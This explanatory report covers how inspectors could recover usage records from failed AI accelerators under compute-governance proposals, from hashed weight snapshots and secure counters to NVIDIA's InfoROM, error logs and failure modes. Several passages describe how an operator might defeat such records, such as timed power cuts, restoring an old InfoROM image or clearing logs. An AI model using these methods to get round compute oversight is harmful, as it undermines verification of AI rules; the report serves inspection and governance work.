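# Recovering usage records from failed or damaged AI accelerators

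## What usage records would an AI chip hold, and what counts as losing them?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as the GPUs (graphics processing units) in data centers. Several proposals for governing AI would have each accelerator store data about how it was used, called a usage record. An inspector from a regulator or treaty body could later read the record to check whether the accelerators' operator had followed a rule, such as a limit on how much computation may go into training one model.

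Accelerators also break. Suppose an inspector picks one at random from an operator's inventory and asks to read its record. The operator answers that the board failed in March and no longer powers on, so the log is lost. This may well be true, but an operator with something to hide would want to say the same thing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), the first paper to set out such a logging scheme in detail, assumes roughly this kind of operator, a "covert adversary" who breaks the rule only if they can still appear compliant. How far the inspector should believe the operator depends on where the record was stored and what the failure did to it.

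### Where a board can keep data

The die, a piece of silicon inside a protective package, does the computing. The same package contains the high-bandwidth memory, the large working memory that holds the model while the die works on it. The package is mounted on a board, which also has parts that convert incoming power to the low voltages the die needs, connectors to the rest of the server, and some small storage chips. One of these chips usually holds the firmware, the low-level software that starts the accelerator. The server has its own general-purpose processor (the host CPU) and disks. It usually also has a management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the hardware and keeps logs.

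Some of this memory is volatile, meaning it holds data only while it has power. High-bandwidth memory stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor, and the charge leaks so fast that circuits have to refresh it many times a second. SRAM, the fast memory on the die itself, is also volatile. Nonvolatile memory keeps its contents with the power off. Flash traps charge behind an insulator, where it can stay for years, and a fuse stores data by permanently burning through a microscopic link. A record that exists only in volatile memory does not survive even an ordinary reboot, so records meant for an inspector have to be saved in nonvolatile memory or sent off the board.

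### Snapshots and hashes

Shavit's scheme starts from the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has too many to fit on one accelerator, so each accelerator holds a shard of millions or billions of them. The training data and settings used up to any point nearly determine the weights at that point, so a copy of the weights can serve as a fingerprint of the training run.

At random moments the firmware briefly freezes the accelerator and copies the shard out of high-bandwidth memory. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just beforehand. The full copy goes to the host CPU, which saves it in long-term storage that the operator controls. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, which is a short, fixed-length string that nobody can feasibly reproduce from different data. Shavit gives two options for the hash.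 The firmware can write it to nonvolatile memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to, or the chip can sign it with a private key and send it to a server that the inspector trusts. With the second option, the chip may not resume work until the server acknowledges receipt.

An inspector checks the chip's serial number, reads the hashes and looks for signs of tampering. The operator then has to provide the weights each hash was computed from, with a transcript of their training (the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights). The two sides test whether that training would have produced those weights, using a procedure that keeps the operator's data confidential.

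The chip itself must keep very little data. In a worked example, Shavit assumes 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, or about 37 a year. If each snapshot's hash is 32 bytes, the length the SHA-256 function produces, a year's record takes up about 1.2 kilobytes and ten years' about 12 kilobytes. By comparison, a shard of a billion weights at two bytes each takes up two gigabytes.

Because the record is split this way, an operator can blame only some losses on a dead board. If the hash survives and the full copy does not, the board failure doesn't explain the loss, since the full copy was on the operator's own disks. If the hash is gone, the operator can still hand over files of weights, but the inspector has nothing to check them against and cannot tell whether some are missing. In the server version, the hash leaves the board before the chip resumes work, so a later failure should lose at most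 the snapshot in progress. Shavit keeps the on-chip version for secure data centers that cut their chips off from outside networks, where a board failure could mean losing the only copy of the hash.

The scheme also needs hardware that accepts only signed firmware, and chipmakers who sign only firmware that does the logging. It did not cover hundreds of thousands of accelerators sold by 2023, many of which lacked the necessary security features.

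### Counters and secure memory

A running total of the work done is a simpler record than a series of snapshots. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this as compute accounting. Meters on the chip count things like arithmetic operations and memory transfers, and the chip signs the totals with its own key so that an inspector can tell which device they came from. Accelerators already have performance counters that do much of this counting for debugging, but the user can reset them, whereas a secure meter would be out of the user's control.

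The total must not reset to zero when someone switches the chip off, so O'Gara and colleagues add monotonic counters, which can only go up and keep their value without power. Flash memory is slow to write and wears out with rewriting, so it cannot track a quantity that changes a quadrillion times a second. SRAM is fast enough but loses its contents without power. They therefore hold the running value in SRAM and copy it to flash at intervals, say once an hour. A capacitor stores enough energy for one last copy when the power drops.

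If the capacitor failed, a power cut under an honest operator would lose at most an hour's count. Shavit puts the speed of an H100, a data-center GPU from NVIDIA, at 10¹⁵ operations per second, so an hour is at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is less than a millionth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. But a dishonest operator who cut the power every fifty minutes might keep the stored total from ever rising, and O'Gara and colleagues warn designers about power loss timed by an adversary. One alternative they mention is to round the counter up by a set amount at every start, so that frequent restarts would raise the recorded total. Another is to burn one fuse per increment, which nobody could reverse, but this suits only rare events, such as the activation of a license.

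A lifetime total for a chip running at H100 speed fits in ten bytes. Unlike a list of hashes, the total is a single number, and each update overwrites the previous value. Losing it therefore means losing the chip's whole history unless someone had already copied the total elsewhere.

Both kinds of record depend on secure memory, which is nonvolatile storage that only one intended component can read and write. O'Gara and colleagues say the configuration storage in ordinary chip designs nearly meets this need, and the main differences are that secure memory must be rewritten more often and needs stricter security. They still list how to make it reliably persistent as a research question.

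In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated how close twenty mechanisms are to use, on a four-step scale from deployable now to speculative. Both on-chip metering and Shavit's kind of proof of training were rated "requires R&D", which means technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari repeats an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If the firms started now, the mechanisms would be that widespread some time between 2032 and the end of 2034.

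The designs that Ansari compares would also store the count in different places, which strongly affects whether it survives when the accelerator fails. One design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the die, each tracking a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Damage that destroys the die would probably destroy these blocks too. Another uses a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, which could in principle stay intact when the accelerator fails. The cheapest design adapts the existing performance counters, and Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined operator.

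In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are somewhat more hopeful about the separate processor. They think one version, which could save snapshots of an accelerator's memory, could go from design to testing in under two years and then fit onto existing chips. Most of the other approaches they cover need years of research, and they stress that physical inspections can often replace missing technology.

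They also offer a way to measure how much a missing record matters. In their account, a data center verifies as many of its chip-hours as it can, then argues that the unverified remainder is too small for a violation. A dead board without a log adds its hours to that remainder. By Shavit's figures, a training run of about 10²⁵ operations takes some 115,000 H100-days at full speed, so a board missing a year of records adds about 0.3 percent of such a run, and hiding a whole run would take more than 300 such boards.

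### The legal position in late 2026

No law in the main jurisdictions seems to require an on-chip usage log. In April 2026, Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers to report their own compute figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. The US reporting rule, Executive Order 14110, was no longer in force by then.

The closest US bill, the Chip Security Act, is about location. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or something physical,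 and periodic audits at the customer's site would qualify. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company attestations or location pings. None of these records what a chip computed. Dead boards would cause problems here as well, because a chip that stops responding to pings may have failed or may have been smuggled, and someone would have to check in person.

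The Act has moved quickly in recent months. A plan to add three China-focused export-control measures to the annual defense bill was already under way in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two companion bills (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Five days later, a senior House Republican released the text of a defense bill that would further restrict China's access to AI chips. The House had not yet voted on the bill but could do so that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

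Faisal reports that NVIDIA, on its own initiative, will require firms outside the US that rent out AI computing to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. But this is a condition on customers, and its reported purpose is again tracking. For now, an inspector with a dead board would have to rely on whatever NVIDIA and other makers already store for maintenance.

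### Four meanings of "lost"

An operator who reports a lost log could be describing any of four conditions, and they call for different evidence.

The record may *never have been written*. The last hour of a count may still have been in SRAM when the power failed. Snapshots come at random, so at Shavit's example rate an accelerator that ran for thirty days without tampering still has about a 5 percent chance of an empty log. Some accelerators might be exempt from logging, for education or small-scale research. Shavit also anticipates that an operator might put off installing the logging firmware until shortly before an inspection. A laboratory cannot recover data that never existed, so the useful questions are how the logger was designed and what hours the accelerator ran.

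A record is *written but unreachable* when the stored bits are intact but the usual way of reading them is broken. Normally, software on the server requests the log from the accelerator, which works only if the board powers on and the die responds. A burnt-out power component can prevent this without damaging the flash chip a few centimeters away. Whether a record is unreachable depends on who is trying to read it, since a laboratory that can take the memory chip off the board may recover a log that the operator's technicians cannot.

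A record is *readable but undecipherable* when every bit can be read but the data is encrypted and the key is missing. The key may have been inside a die that no longer works. O'Gara and colleagues also describe enclosures with tiny manufacturing variations that the chip measures to derive the key. Opening the enclosure changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer derive the correct key. Accidental damage to the enclosure might well have the same effect.

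*Physically destroyed* means that the trapped charge or burnt link that encoded the bits no longer exists, either because someone crushed the memory chip or because heat drained the charge. Some proposals include deliberate destruction. O'Gara and colleagues discuss reactive particles on the die that ignite when sensors detect tampering, and Ansari describes designs that wipe their secrets by blowing fuses. If an electrical fault set off such a safeguard, the inspector would find much the same damage as after tampering.

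## What do accelerator boards already record about their own use?

Accelerator boards already store some of their own history for maintenance rather than oversight. Technicians use it to judge whether a board is wearing out and whether the maker should replace it. The details below are for NVIDIA's data-center GPUs and the servers around them, and other makers' boards may differ.

### The InfoROM

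An NVIDIA board stores its records mainly in the InfoROM, a small nonvolatile memory for the GPU's identity, configuration and error history. NVIDIA divides this memory into objects, each for one kind of data. The manual for nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line monitoring tool, lists objects for the server maker's settings, memory errors, power management and the "black box" data described below.

The identity data includes the board's part number and serial number. NVIDIA also prints the serial number on the board, so an inspector can check that the stored record belongs to that board.

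The configuration data shows how someone last set up the board, including whether error correction is on and whether several virtual machines can share the GPU. The Linux kernel's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes these settings for Hopper (the H100's generation) and its successor, Blackwell. Each setting has an active value for the current session and a persistent value in the InfoROM, which applies from the next start. The data includes no history of earlier values, so it shows little about use.

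### Memory errors

Memory sometimes returns a wrong bit. Data-center GPUs store extra bits, called an error-correcting code (ECC), with the data so that the hardware can repair one wrong bit and detect two. The driver, which is the server software that controls the GPU, saves lifetime error counts in the InfoROM.

NVIDIA's *Dynamic Page Retirement* (2019) describes how the driver handled memory errors on GPUs of that time, such as the V100. The driver wrote the address of each error to the InfoROM. After one double-bit error, or two single-bit errors at the same address, it added the surrounding page, a 64-kilobyte block of memory, to a list of retired pages in the InfoROM. It stopped using the page the next time it started the GPU. The list had room for 64 pages, and a customer could return a board once 60 were listed. The InfoROM could also hold between 192 and 600 error addresses, depending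 on the model, and the driver dropped any beyond that.

Drivers from version 410.72 onward could also report when each page retirement happened. These dates are more useful to an inspector than the counts. If the driver retired a page on 12 June, the board had power and a working driver that day, so it can't have permanently failed in March. However, the time presumably comes from the server's clock, which the operator controls. A board with reliable memory may also never retire a page, so an empty list doesn't indicate how much the board ran.

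The A100 and later GPUs replace rows of memory instead of retiring pages. Each bank of memory has a few spare rows, and the driver swaps one in for a faulty row. NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics* gives an example with 640 banks and up to eight spare rows in each. Of these banks, 635 still have all eight, three have seven and two have one, so the driver has replaced at least 17 rows. The driver records each replacement in the InfoROM, and monitoring software reports the number of entries.

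For these newer GPUs, however, the standard query returns only counts and status flags, without dates. The dates were the most useful part of the older record, and current hardware may not keep them, though the driver could store dates that the query leaves out.

The last error before a failure can also go unrecorded. In the 2019 document, NVIDIA warns that this can happen in persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded while no program is using the GPU. If a job ended in this mode while the driver was logging an error, the page retirement might never reach the InfoROM. This happened most often when a system was shutting down because of a double-bit error, which is when an inspector would most want the entry. A newer way of keeping the driver loaded avoids the problem.

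### The black-box object

The driver also saves a black-box object (BBX) in the InfoROM. Its most useful entry for an inspector is the running time, which NVIDIA's *nvmlBBXTimeData_v1_t Struct Reference* (2026) defines as the total number of seconds the driver has been loaded on the GPU. The query returns it as a 32-bit number, which can count up to about 136 years.

Software reads the running time through NVML, NVIDIA's library for monitoring GPUs. NVIDIA's *Change Log* lists the query as new in version 595. The driver may have been storing the total before then, since NVIDIA offers the query for all products with an InfoROM. If so, boards already in use when the query appeared might have a lifetime total.

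While running, the driver collects black-box data and writes it to the InfoROM from time to time. NVIDIA calls each write a flush. A sudden failure would lose any data collected since the last flush. NVIDIA's interface references don't give the interval between flushes, so it's hard to say whether the lost data would cover minutes or days.

An older query in NVIDIA's *Device Queries* returns the time and duration of the last flush since the driver loaded. If there has been none, the query returns a "not ready" error, and a comment in NVIDIA's driver source code describes the same behavior. So even if someone repaired a dead board, this query would not show when the last flush before the failure happened. A laboratory that read the InfoROM directly might find the date, if the driver stores it there.

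All of these queries need a working GPU. If the GPU has stopped responding, they return an error indicating this, and the record is unreachable even though it was written.

### What would 5,000 hours show?

Suppose an operator says that a board spent its life in a storeroom as a spare, and an inspector finds a running time of 18 million seconds, or 5,000 hours. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, Shavit's figure for an H100, the board can have done at most

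18,000,000 × 10¹⁵ = 1.8 × 10²² operations.

That is 0.18 percent of the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. An operator would need more than 550 such boards running at full speed for all 5,000 hours to reach the threshold.

The reading refutes the operator's claim that the board sat unused. A board in a storeroom has no driver loaded, and 5,000 hours is about 208 days, far longer than factory testing should take. If the operator bought the board used, a previous owner could have accumulated those hours, so a reading from the date of purchase would help. The difference between any two readings is the time the driver was loaded between them, so regular readings would also limit how much history a later failure could hide.

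The operator might then claim instead that the board was installed in a server but idle. The running time can't rule this out. On Linux, the driver normally unloads when no program is using the GPU, but persistence mode keeps it loaded, and an idle board then adds hours as fast as a busy one. The running time also doesn't show what the board computed, since it would be the same whether the board spent 5,000 hours simulating weather or training a language model.

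The cap on total computation uses a figure of 10¹⁵, which is roughly right for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which would raise the cap to 3.6 × 10²². The cap also assumes that the driver always updated the total. An operator who could run a modified driver might be able to prevent those updates, and NVIDIA's references don't explain what, if anything, would stop them.

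Energy consumption would be a better guide to past use than time, because a busy GPU draws several times as much power as an idle one. NVIDIA's GPUs report a running total of energy in millijoules, but it resets to zero whenever the driver reloads. They also report how busy they are, but each reading covers at most one second.

One exception is a wear gauge for the power-smoothing circuits on some recent GPUs. These circuits even out swings in power draw in large data centers, and they wear down with use. The nvidia-smi manual includes a reading for the percentage of their life remaining. A low value might suggest that the board had spent a long time in a large cluster, but the manual doesn't cover where the GPU stores this figure or whether it would survive a failure.

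### Can the owner reset the InfoROM?

If operators could reset these records, they could make a heavily used board look new. On older NVIDIA GPUs, an administrator could clear the lifetime error counts with a single command, but the command doesn't work on the A100 generation or later. The nvidia-smi manual lists no command for resetting the running time.

An administrator can turn off error correction, and the change takes effect at the next reboot. According to NVIDIA's 2019 document, the GPU then detects no new memory errors and the driver retires no more pages. Someone who wanted to avoid leaving dated entries could do this from the start, at the risk of corrupting their own training runs.

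A more serious possibility is overwriting the whole InfoROM. A forum post, *nvidia nvflash 5.449 adds support for cheap notebooks*, reproduces the help text of NVIDIA's 2018 tool for updating GPU firmware. The tool could save the InfoROM to a file and write a file back to it, and this version supported the V100. An operator who saved a copy when the board was new and restored it two years later might have reset the recorded running time to nearly zero. This would have worked only if the tool also restored the black-box object, which the help text doesn't specify. It's also unclear whether NVIDIA's current tools allow this on an H100.

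The InfoROM has checksums, short values computed from the data, which software can recompute to check for corruption. They work well against accidental damage, but a forger who knew the method could change the data and calculate a new checksum, unless the calculation used a secret key.

The 2018 tool could also copy the InfoROM into a recovery image on the board. If current boards have such a copy, an inspector could compare it with the main InfoROM. A higher running time in the copy would be strong evidence of tampering.

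### The firmware flash and the chip that guards it

The GPU's firmware is also in flash on the board. Designers normally use NOR flash for small amounts of code like this, while the server's SSDs use the denser NAND flash. Linux kernel documentation describes the firmware on NVIDIA GPUs as a series of images. The GPU reads them as it starts, and the driver reads them later.

The board's flash memory stores firmware and changes only when someone installs an update, so it doesn't keep a history of use. The firmware version can still help date a failure. If the flash on a dead board contains firmware that NVIDIA released in June, the board failed no earlier than June.

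On at least some H100 boards, a separate security chip called an external root of trust guards the flash. According to a reply in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum about the H100's security processors, this chip starts before the GPU, checks the firmware and controls updates to it. A security processor inside the GPU then checks the firmware again. The external chip can also report on the contents of the flash without involving the server's main processor. The reply doesn't mention any log of use in the chip.

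If the InfoROM is in the same flash chip as the firmware, a laboratory would have to find and read only one chip, and the external root of trust might control access to both the firmware and the InfoROM. On one consumer card, the GeForce GTX 1650 Super, a single one-megabyte flash chip holds the firmware and, near the end, a 16-kilobyte InfoROM.

The 2018 tool's help text suggests a similar arrangement on data-center boards of that period. It describes the same command in one place as writing a license to the InfoROM and in another as writing it to the EEPROM, the tool's name for the firmware chip. For the H100, NVIDIA documents that software reads the InfoROM "from the flash" but apparently doesn't specify which flash chip. The InfoROM seems likely to share a chip with the firmware, but no public document confirms or rules this out, so an inspector would have to ask NVIDIA or trace the connections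 on a board.

### Management controllers and neighboring chips

An H100 server can have more than one management controller. *Version 1.1.0*, NVIDIA's firmware release notes for its eight-GPU DGX H100 server, lists one for the whole server and another on the tray that holds the GPUs. Each has its own firmware and so needs its own nonvolatile memory.

These controllers can query a GPU "out of band", over a separate connection that doesn't depend on the server's operating system. The data NVIDIA makes available this way includes error statistics and the number of replaced memory rows. Google has published management-controller code that requests the number of spare rows left. A controller that saved this data would have a partial copy of the InfoROM. That copy would probably survive the accelerator board's failure, because the server's main controller is not on that board.

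It is harder to find out how much the controllers save. NVIDIA's *Collateral References* lists a specification for out-of-band management of Hopper servers and a catalog of the measurements its data-center products report, but gives only their document numbers on NVIDIA's portal. Management controllers generally log events such as power-ons, overheating and hardware faults, and an administrator can usually clear the log. Dated power-ons would show when the server was running, but not which of its GPUs were in use or for what.

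The NVSwitch chips on the tray, which carry data between the GPUs in a server, also have their own InfoROM and black box. NVIDIA's driver source code for one generation of the switch includes a function that adds error codes to the black box. Another function receives the time and the operating system's version when the driver loads the black box, but the declaration alone doesn't show whether the function saves them. NVIDIA's code for a later generation has the same error-logging function.

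If one GPU in an eight-GPU server fails, the inspector can also read the running times of the other seven. These should be close to the failed GPU's running time unless someone has moved boards between servers. Reading them may be quicker than getting the running time from the failed board's own flash.

### Fault logs in power-control chips

The chips that manage a board's power may record what went wrong just before the board failed. One such chip, Texas Instruments' *TPS25990* (2022), monitors incoming power and can cut it off. It is a general-purpose chip and may not be on any particular accelerator board, but it gives an idea of how small these logs are.

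The chip has slots for seven events. A timer restarts at each event and counts up to 15 in steps whose length the board's designer can choose. A flag shows whether the timer has run past 15. An engineer can therefore tell whether the latest event was recent, but can't determine its date. A command for clearing faults resets both the timer and the pointer that shows how many slots are full.

The events are stored in RAM, so they disappear when the chip loses power, as it probably will if the power supply has failed. They survive only if another component, perhaps a management controller, has already copied them to nonvolatile memory. A surviving copy could help explain why the board failed, but would show almost nothing about what the board had been used for.

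### Logs on the server and in the cluster

The most detailed records are in the operating system's log, not on the board. When the driver detects a GPU error, it writes a numbered message, called an Xid, to that log. Xid 63 means the driver has recorded a replaced row in the InfoROM, and Xid 64 means it tried and failed. Xids 94 and 95, which report memory errors that the hardware could not correct, include the ID of the program that was running, at least in NVIDIA's examples.

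An inspector can compare the InfoROM with the server's log. Each replaced row recorded in the InfoROM should have a matching Xid 63 message in the log, normally with a date. If messages are missing, the operator may have deleted them. The cause could also be innocent, since the board may have come from another server, or the server may delete old logs automatically to save space.

An administrator can also turn on accounting mode, in which the driver keeps statistics for each program that uses the GPU. Recent versions of NVML can return additional figures for how busy each program kept the GPU. Accounting mode is the closest thing in NVIDIA's monitoring software to a usage log, but its list of records has a fixed length, and new entries overwrite the oldest. The administrator can also clear the list with one command or leave accounting mode off.

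In a large cluster, the software that assigns jobs to GPUs usually keeps its own database of who ran which job, on which machines and for how long, which can cover years of work. Like the full snapshots in Shavit's scheme, this database is on storage that the operator controls, so a board's failure would not explain its loss. For the same reason, the operator could have edited it.

Today's boards therefore hold traces of use, not the logs that governance proposals describe. The running time comes closest because, like the meters that O'Gara and colleagues propose, it keeps a lifetime total in nonvolatile memory. But it counts seconds instead of operations, and NVIDIA's reference describes no signature that would prove which chip the number came from. Nothing on the board resembles Shavit's hashes of model weights. An inspector who recovered every byte from a dead board might learn how long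 it had run and how its memory had aged, but would still need the operator's files to find out what it had trained.

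## Which failures leave the stored record readable?

An operator may call a GPU dead because of frozen firmware, a burnt-out resistor or a fire in the server room, but these have very different effects on a stored record. The InfoROM is in flash memory, which keeps its contents whether or not the die works. Most failures occur in other parts, such as the die, the high-bandwidth memory, the power components or the connectors. These failures block the usual route to the record but probably don't change it.

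That conclusion depends mainly on where the parts are on the board. Researchers have published a lot about how often accelerators fail, but almost nothing about what data remained in a failed accelerator's flash memory.

### Errors are not permanent failures

Most published figures on GPU failures count errors, but a GPU can have thousands of errors and keep working. Errors far outnumbered failed GPUs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of Delta's logs, from January 2022 to May 2024. Its main counts include 848 A100s and A40s but exclude 320 H100s, which were newly installed.

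In this study, an error is an Xid message in the server's log. The researchers chose types that were common and serious, and left out two that users' own programs usually cause. They counted identical messages from one GPU within five seconds of each other as one error. They also counted each row of memory that the driver marked for replacement, although marking a row is part of a repair.

Of the 63,253 errors found, 61 percent were uncontained memory errors, in which the GPU fails to keep bad data from affecting other programs. Another 30 percent came from the memory management unit, which translates memory addresses. Software bugs probably caused many of these, since a program that tries to access an invalid address causes the same error. The NVLink connections between GPUs accounted for 5 percent, and the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor that takes over some of the driver's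 work, for 3 percent.

However, one GPU produced 99 percent of the uncontained memory errors, or about three-fifths of all the errors in the study. The researchers excluded these errors when comparing memory with other hardware. They rated the GSP the most vulnerable hardware component, because nearly every GSP error made the GPU unusable until someone reset it or rebooted the server.

The study does not report how many of the 63,253 errors a reset or reboot cleared, but it lists a recovery action for each type of error. The types that call for a reset, a reboot or an engineer's intervention account for 44,221 errors, or 70 percent. The number of actual resets must have been far smaller, since one reset can end a burst of thousands of errors. The remaining 30 percent were nearly all memory-management errors, which often disappear when the program tries again.

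*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same project, covers 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors, and engineers replaced four of the GPUs. The H100s had 1,821, and engineers replaced two. Across both groups, that is roughly one replacement per 2,800 errors. Engineers replaced about 0.4 percent of the A100s per year.

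Six replacements are too few to give a reliable rate. The count also leaves out Delta's testing period, when errors were about ten times as frequent and engineers replaced other faulty hardware. Still, an operator's log of 14,821 errors on a cluster like this would be very weak evidence of how many boards had permanently failed.

The word "fatal" can mislead in the same way. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting interrupted training, calls a failure fatal if the hardware needs a reset, repair or replacement before reuse. A GPU that works again after a two-minute reset would count as a fatal failure. The paper cites two figures for failures that don't require a reset, repair or replacement. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, while restarting the training processes could resolve 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. Neither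 figure gives the share of boards that died, because the remaining failures include any that a reset would have fixed.

### Frozen firmware and lost connections

A GPU can stop responding while all its parts still work. In one incident on Delta, the GSP on an A100 stopped responding to the driver, and the user's job failed. Engineers waited for the other jobs on that server to finish and then rebooted it. The wait and the reboot together took 23 hours. During that time the driver probably could not have read the InfoROM, but the flash that stores it was undamaged.

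A GPU can also "fall off the bus", meaning the server can no longer reach it over their shared connection. Cui and colleagues say the usual cause is a loose connection or contacts that fail after repeated heating and cooling. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article last updated in March 2026, describes how GPUs in one server model can also disappear because of poor signals through the retimers, chips that clean up and resend data between the GPU and the server. The GPUs may reappear after the power is cut and restored, and the affected slots can change each time. Dell's remedy is a firmware update.

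An inspector can't always get around such problems by using the management controller, which has its own connection to the GPU. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *GPU has fallen off the bus (Xid 79)*, a user describes A100s that had disappeared from both the operating system and the management controller. The user suspects a fault below the driver, possibly in one of the switches that connect GPUs to the server. Moving such a board to a working server would be a sensible first test, and if the fault was in the switch, the InfoROM should then be readable.

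When a server freezes, an inspector can lose the most recent data if the driver had not yet written it. Delta's engineers recorded 27 server lockups among the A100s and nine among the H100s. Cui and colleagues mention these because the driver can fail to log the error before the server locks up. But Delta sends its logs to central storage in real time, so everything logged before a lockup was already saved there.

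### Failed resistors, power parts and connectors

A resistor caused one well-documented wave of permanent GPU failures on Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Titan had 18,688 NVIDIA K20X GPUs, one in each node (a computer in the cluster). Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues (2018) report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that in its first two years Titan had fewer failures than its operators had expected. GPU failures began to rise in July 2015, and at the peak Titan was losing an average of 12 nodes a day.

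By late 2016, the investigators had traced the problem to a manufacturing fault "on the card, but not on the GPU chip itself". *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*, by Wang, Oral and colleagues, explains that the manufacturer had used a resistor that was not sulfur-resistant. Silver sulfide formed on the resistor until it no longer conducted, and the GPU stopped working permanently. This could happen even when the GPU was idle, as long as current was flowing through the resistor.

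Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, a summary of later research, dates the start of the failures to 2016 and links them strongly to heat and usage. This fits the finding that idle GPUs could fail too, because heavy use heats the board and heat would speed up the corrosion. The research, by Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), covers more than 100,000 GPU-years and reports that GPU reliability followed the layout of the cooling system in some detail.

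Oak Ridge had replaced about 9,500 GPUs by July 2017, many of them before they failed. NVIDIA had built a model that used the GPUs' age, location and exposure to heat to predict which would fail next. The engineers replaced whole GPU modules because the bad resistor was hard to repair, so each module they discarded after a failure might have had only one broken part and a working die.

Nobody seems to have published a check of the other chips on those boards, so their condition has to be inferred. A resistor that stops conducting generally cuts off current and doesn't send extra voltage elsewhere, so a flash chip on the same board would at worst have lost power, which doesn't affect its data. The sulfur might also have corroded other resistors, including any between the flash and the die, but this would not have changed the stored bits. The exception would be a resistor that sets the output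 of a voltage regulator, because its failure can raise the voltage and damage whatever the regulator supplies.

Titan's GPUs also tended to have repeated double-bit memory errors before they failed completely. These errors caused 47 job failures in the first two months of 2016, compared with 58 in all of 2015. A newer GPU that failed this way would probably leave records of memory errors in the InfoROM and the server's log, which an inspector could compare with the operator's account.

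A power stage is a switching component that helps lower the incoming voltage to the level the die needs. If it stops conducting, the die gets no power and the board appears dead. If it short-circuits, the full incoming voltage may reach the die and destroy it. Flash chips would probably survive either failure, because they use little current and normally have a separate supply at a different voltage from the die's. A laboratory could replace the failed part, or leave the board as it is and power the flash chip from its own equipment.

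Connector faults are the simplest case, because someone can reseat the board or reattach a cable and then read the InfoROM normally. The operator's monitoring may already show which problem it was, because NVIDIA's nvidia-smi tool returns different codes for a badly attached power cable, a corrupted InfoROM and a GPU it can't reach.

### Failed high-bandwidth memory

A fault in the high-bandwidth memory shouldn't damage the record, since the InfoROM appears to be in flash memory elsewhere on the board. The fault may add error entries to the record.

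The GPU usually keeps running, too. On Delta's H100s, row replacement and related safeguards kept the GPU usable after 92 percent of uncorrectable memory errors. The engineers replaced two H100s, which had uncorrectable memory errors and failed row replacements. The driver had reported those errors, so it could still communicate with the GPUs at that point. An inspector who reached them before they left the building could probably have read the InfoROM with an ordinary query. If memory faults kept a GPU from starting, the inspector would need the same methods as for a dead die.

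Delta's H100s produced eight Xid 64 error messages, which Cui and colleagues interpret as failures to replace a memory row because no spare rows were left. NVIDIA's *GPU Debug Guidelines* (2026) instead describe Xid 64 as a failure to record the replacement, and for that reason advise rebooting the server immediately. By NVIDIA's definition, the stored record would be missing that replacement. An inspector who finds Xid 64 in a server's log therefore shouldn't assume that the InfoROM includes every memory fault the GPU had.

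### A dead die

Normally the driver reads the InfoROM through the GPU, which it can't do if the die is dead. The four A100s that Delta's engineers replaced had failed to start. A dead die might have been the cause, but a power fault or damaged firmware could cause the same failure.

A laboratory could still read the flash chip, either by connecting to it on the board or by removing it and reading it in separate equipment (chip-off). Either method should work for today's InfoROM if NVIDIA stores it unencrypted.

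Some proposed usage records would be more vulnerable, such as the allowances that one design in Ansari's comparison keeps in security blocks across the die. A power loss would erase any allowance held in SRAM, whatever caused the failure. Blown fuses would survive a fault elsewhere on the die, but the laboratory would have to find and read them in the silicon, which is much harder than reading a standard flash chip.

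### A surge that reaches the storage chip

A lightning strike or a failed power supply can push too much voltage into a board. The damage to the record depends on whether the excess voltage reaches the flash chip and, if so, which part of the chip it destroys. There seem to be no published cases involving accelerators, so this is inference.

A flash chip has an array of memory cells surrounded by circuits that handle power, commands and data. A surge enters through the chip's pins and is likely to damage those circuits first. The cells could still hold the right charges, but the chip would not respond to any reader, so removing it from the board and reading it in other equipment (chip-off) would fail. A laboratory would have to open the chip and measure the cells more directly. If the surge also reached the cells, it could change or destroy the data.

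### A corrupted InfoROM

A GPU can still work when the record in its InfoROM is corrupted. The driver checks the InfoROM's contents against their checksums at certain times and reports corruption if they don't match. Huawei Cloud's *How Do I Handle the infoROM Error?* explains that the driver then ignores some or all of the contents. This may affect saved data on memory errors, so the GPU might keep using memory pages that the driver should have retired.

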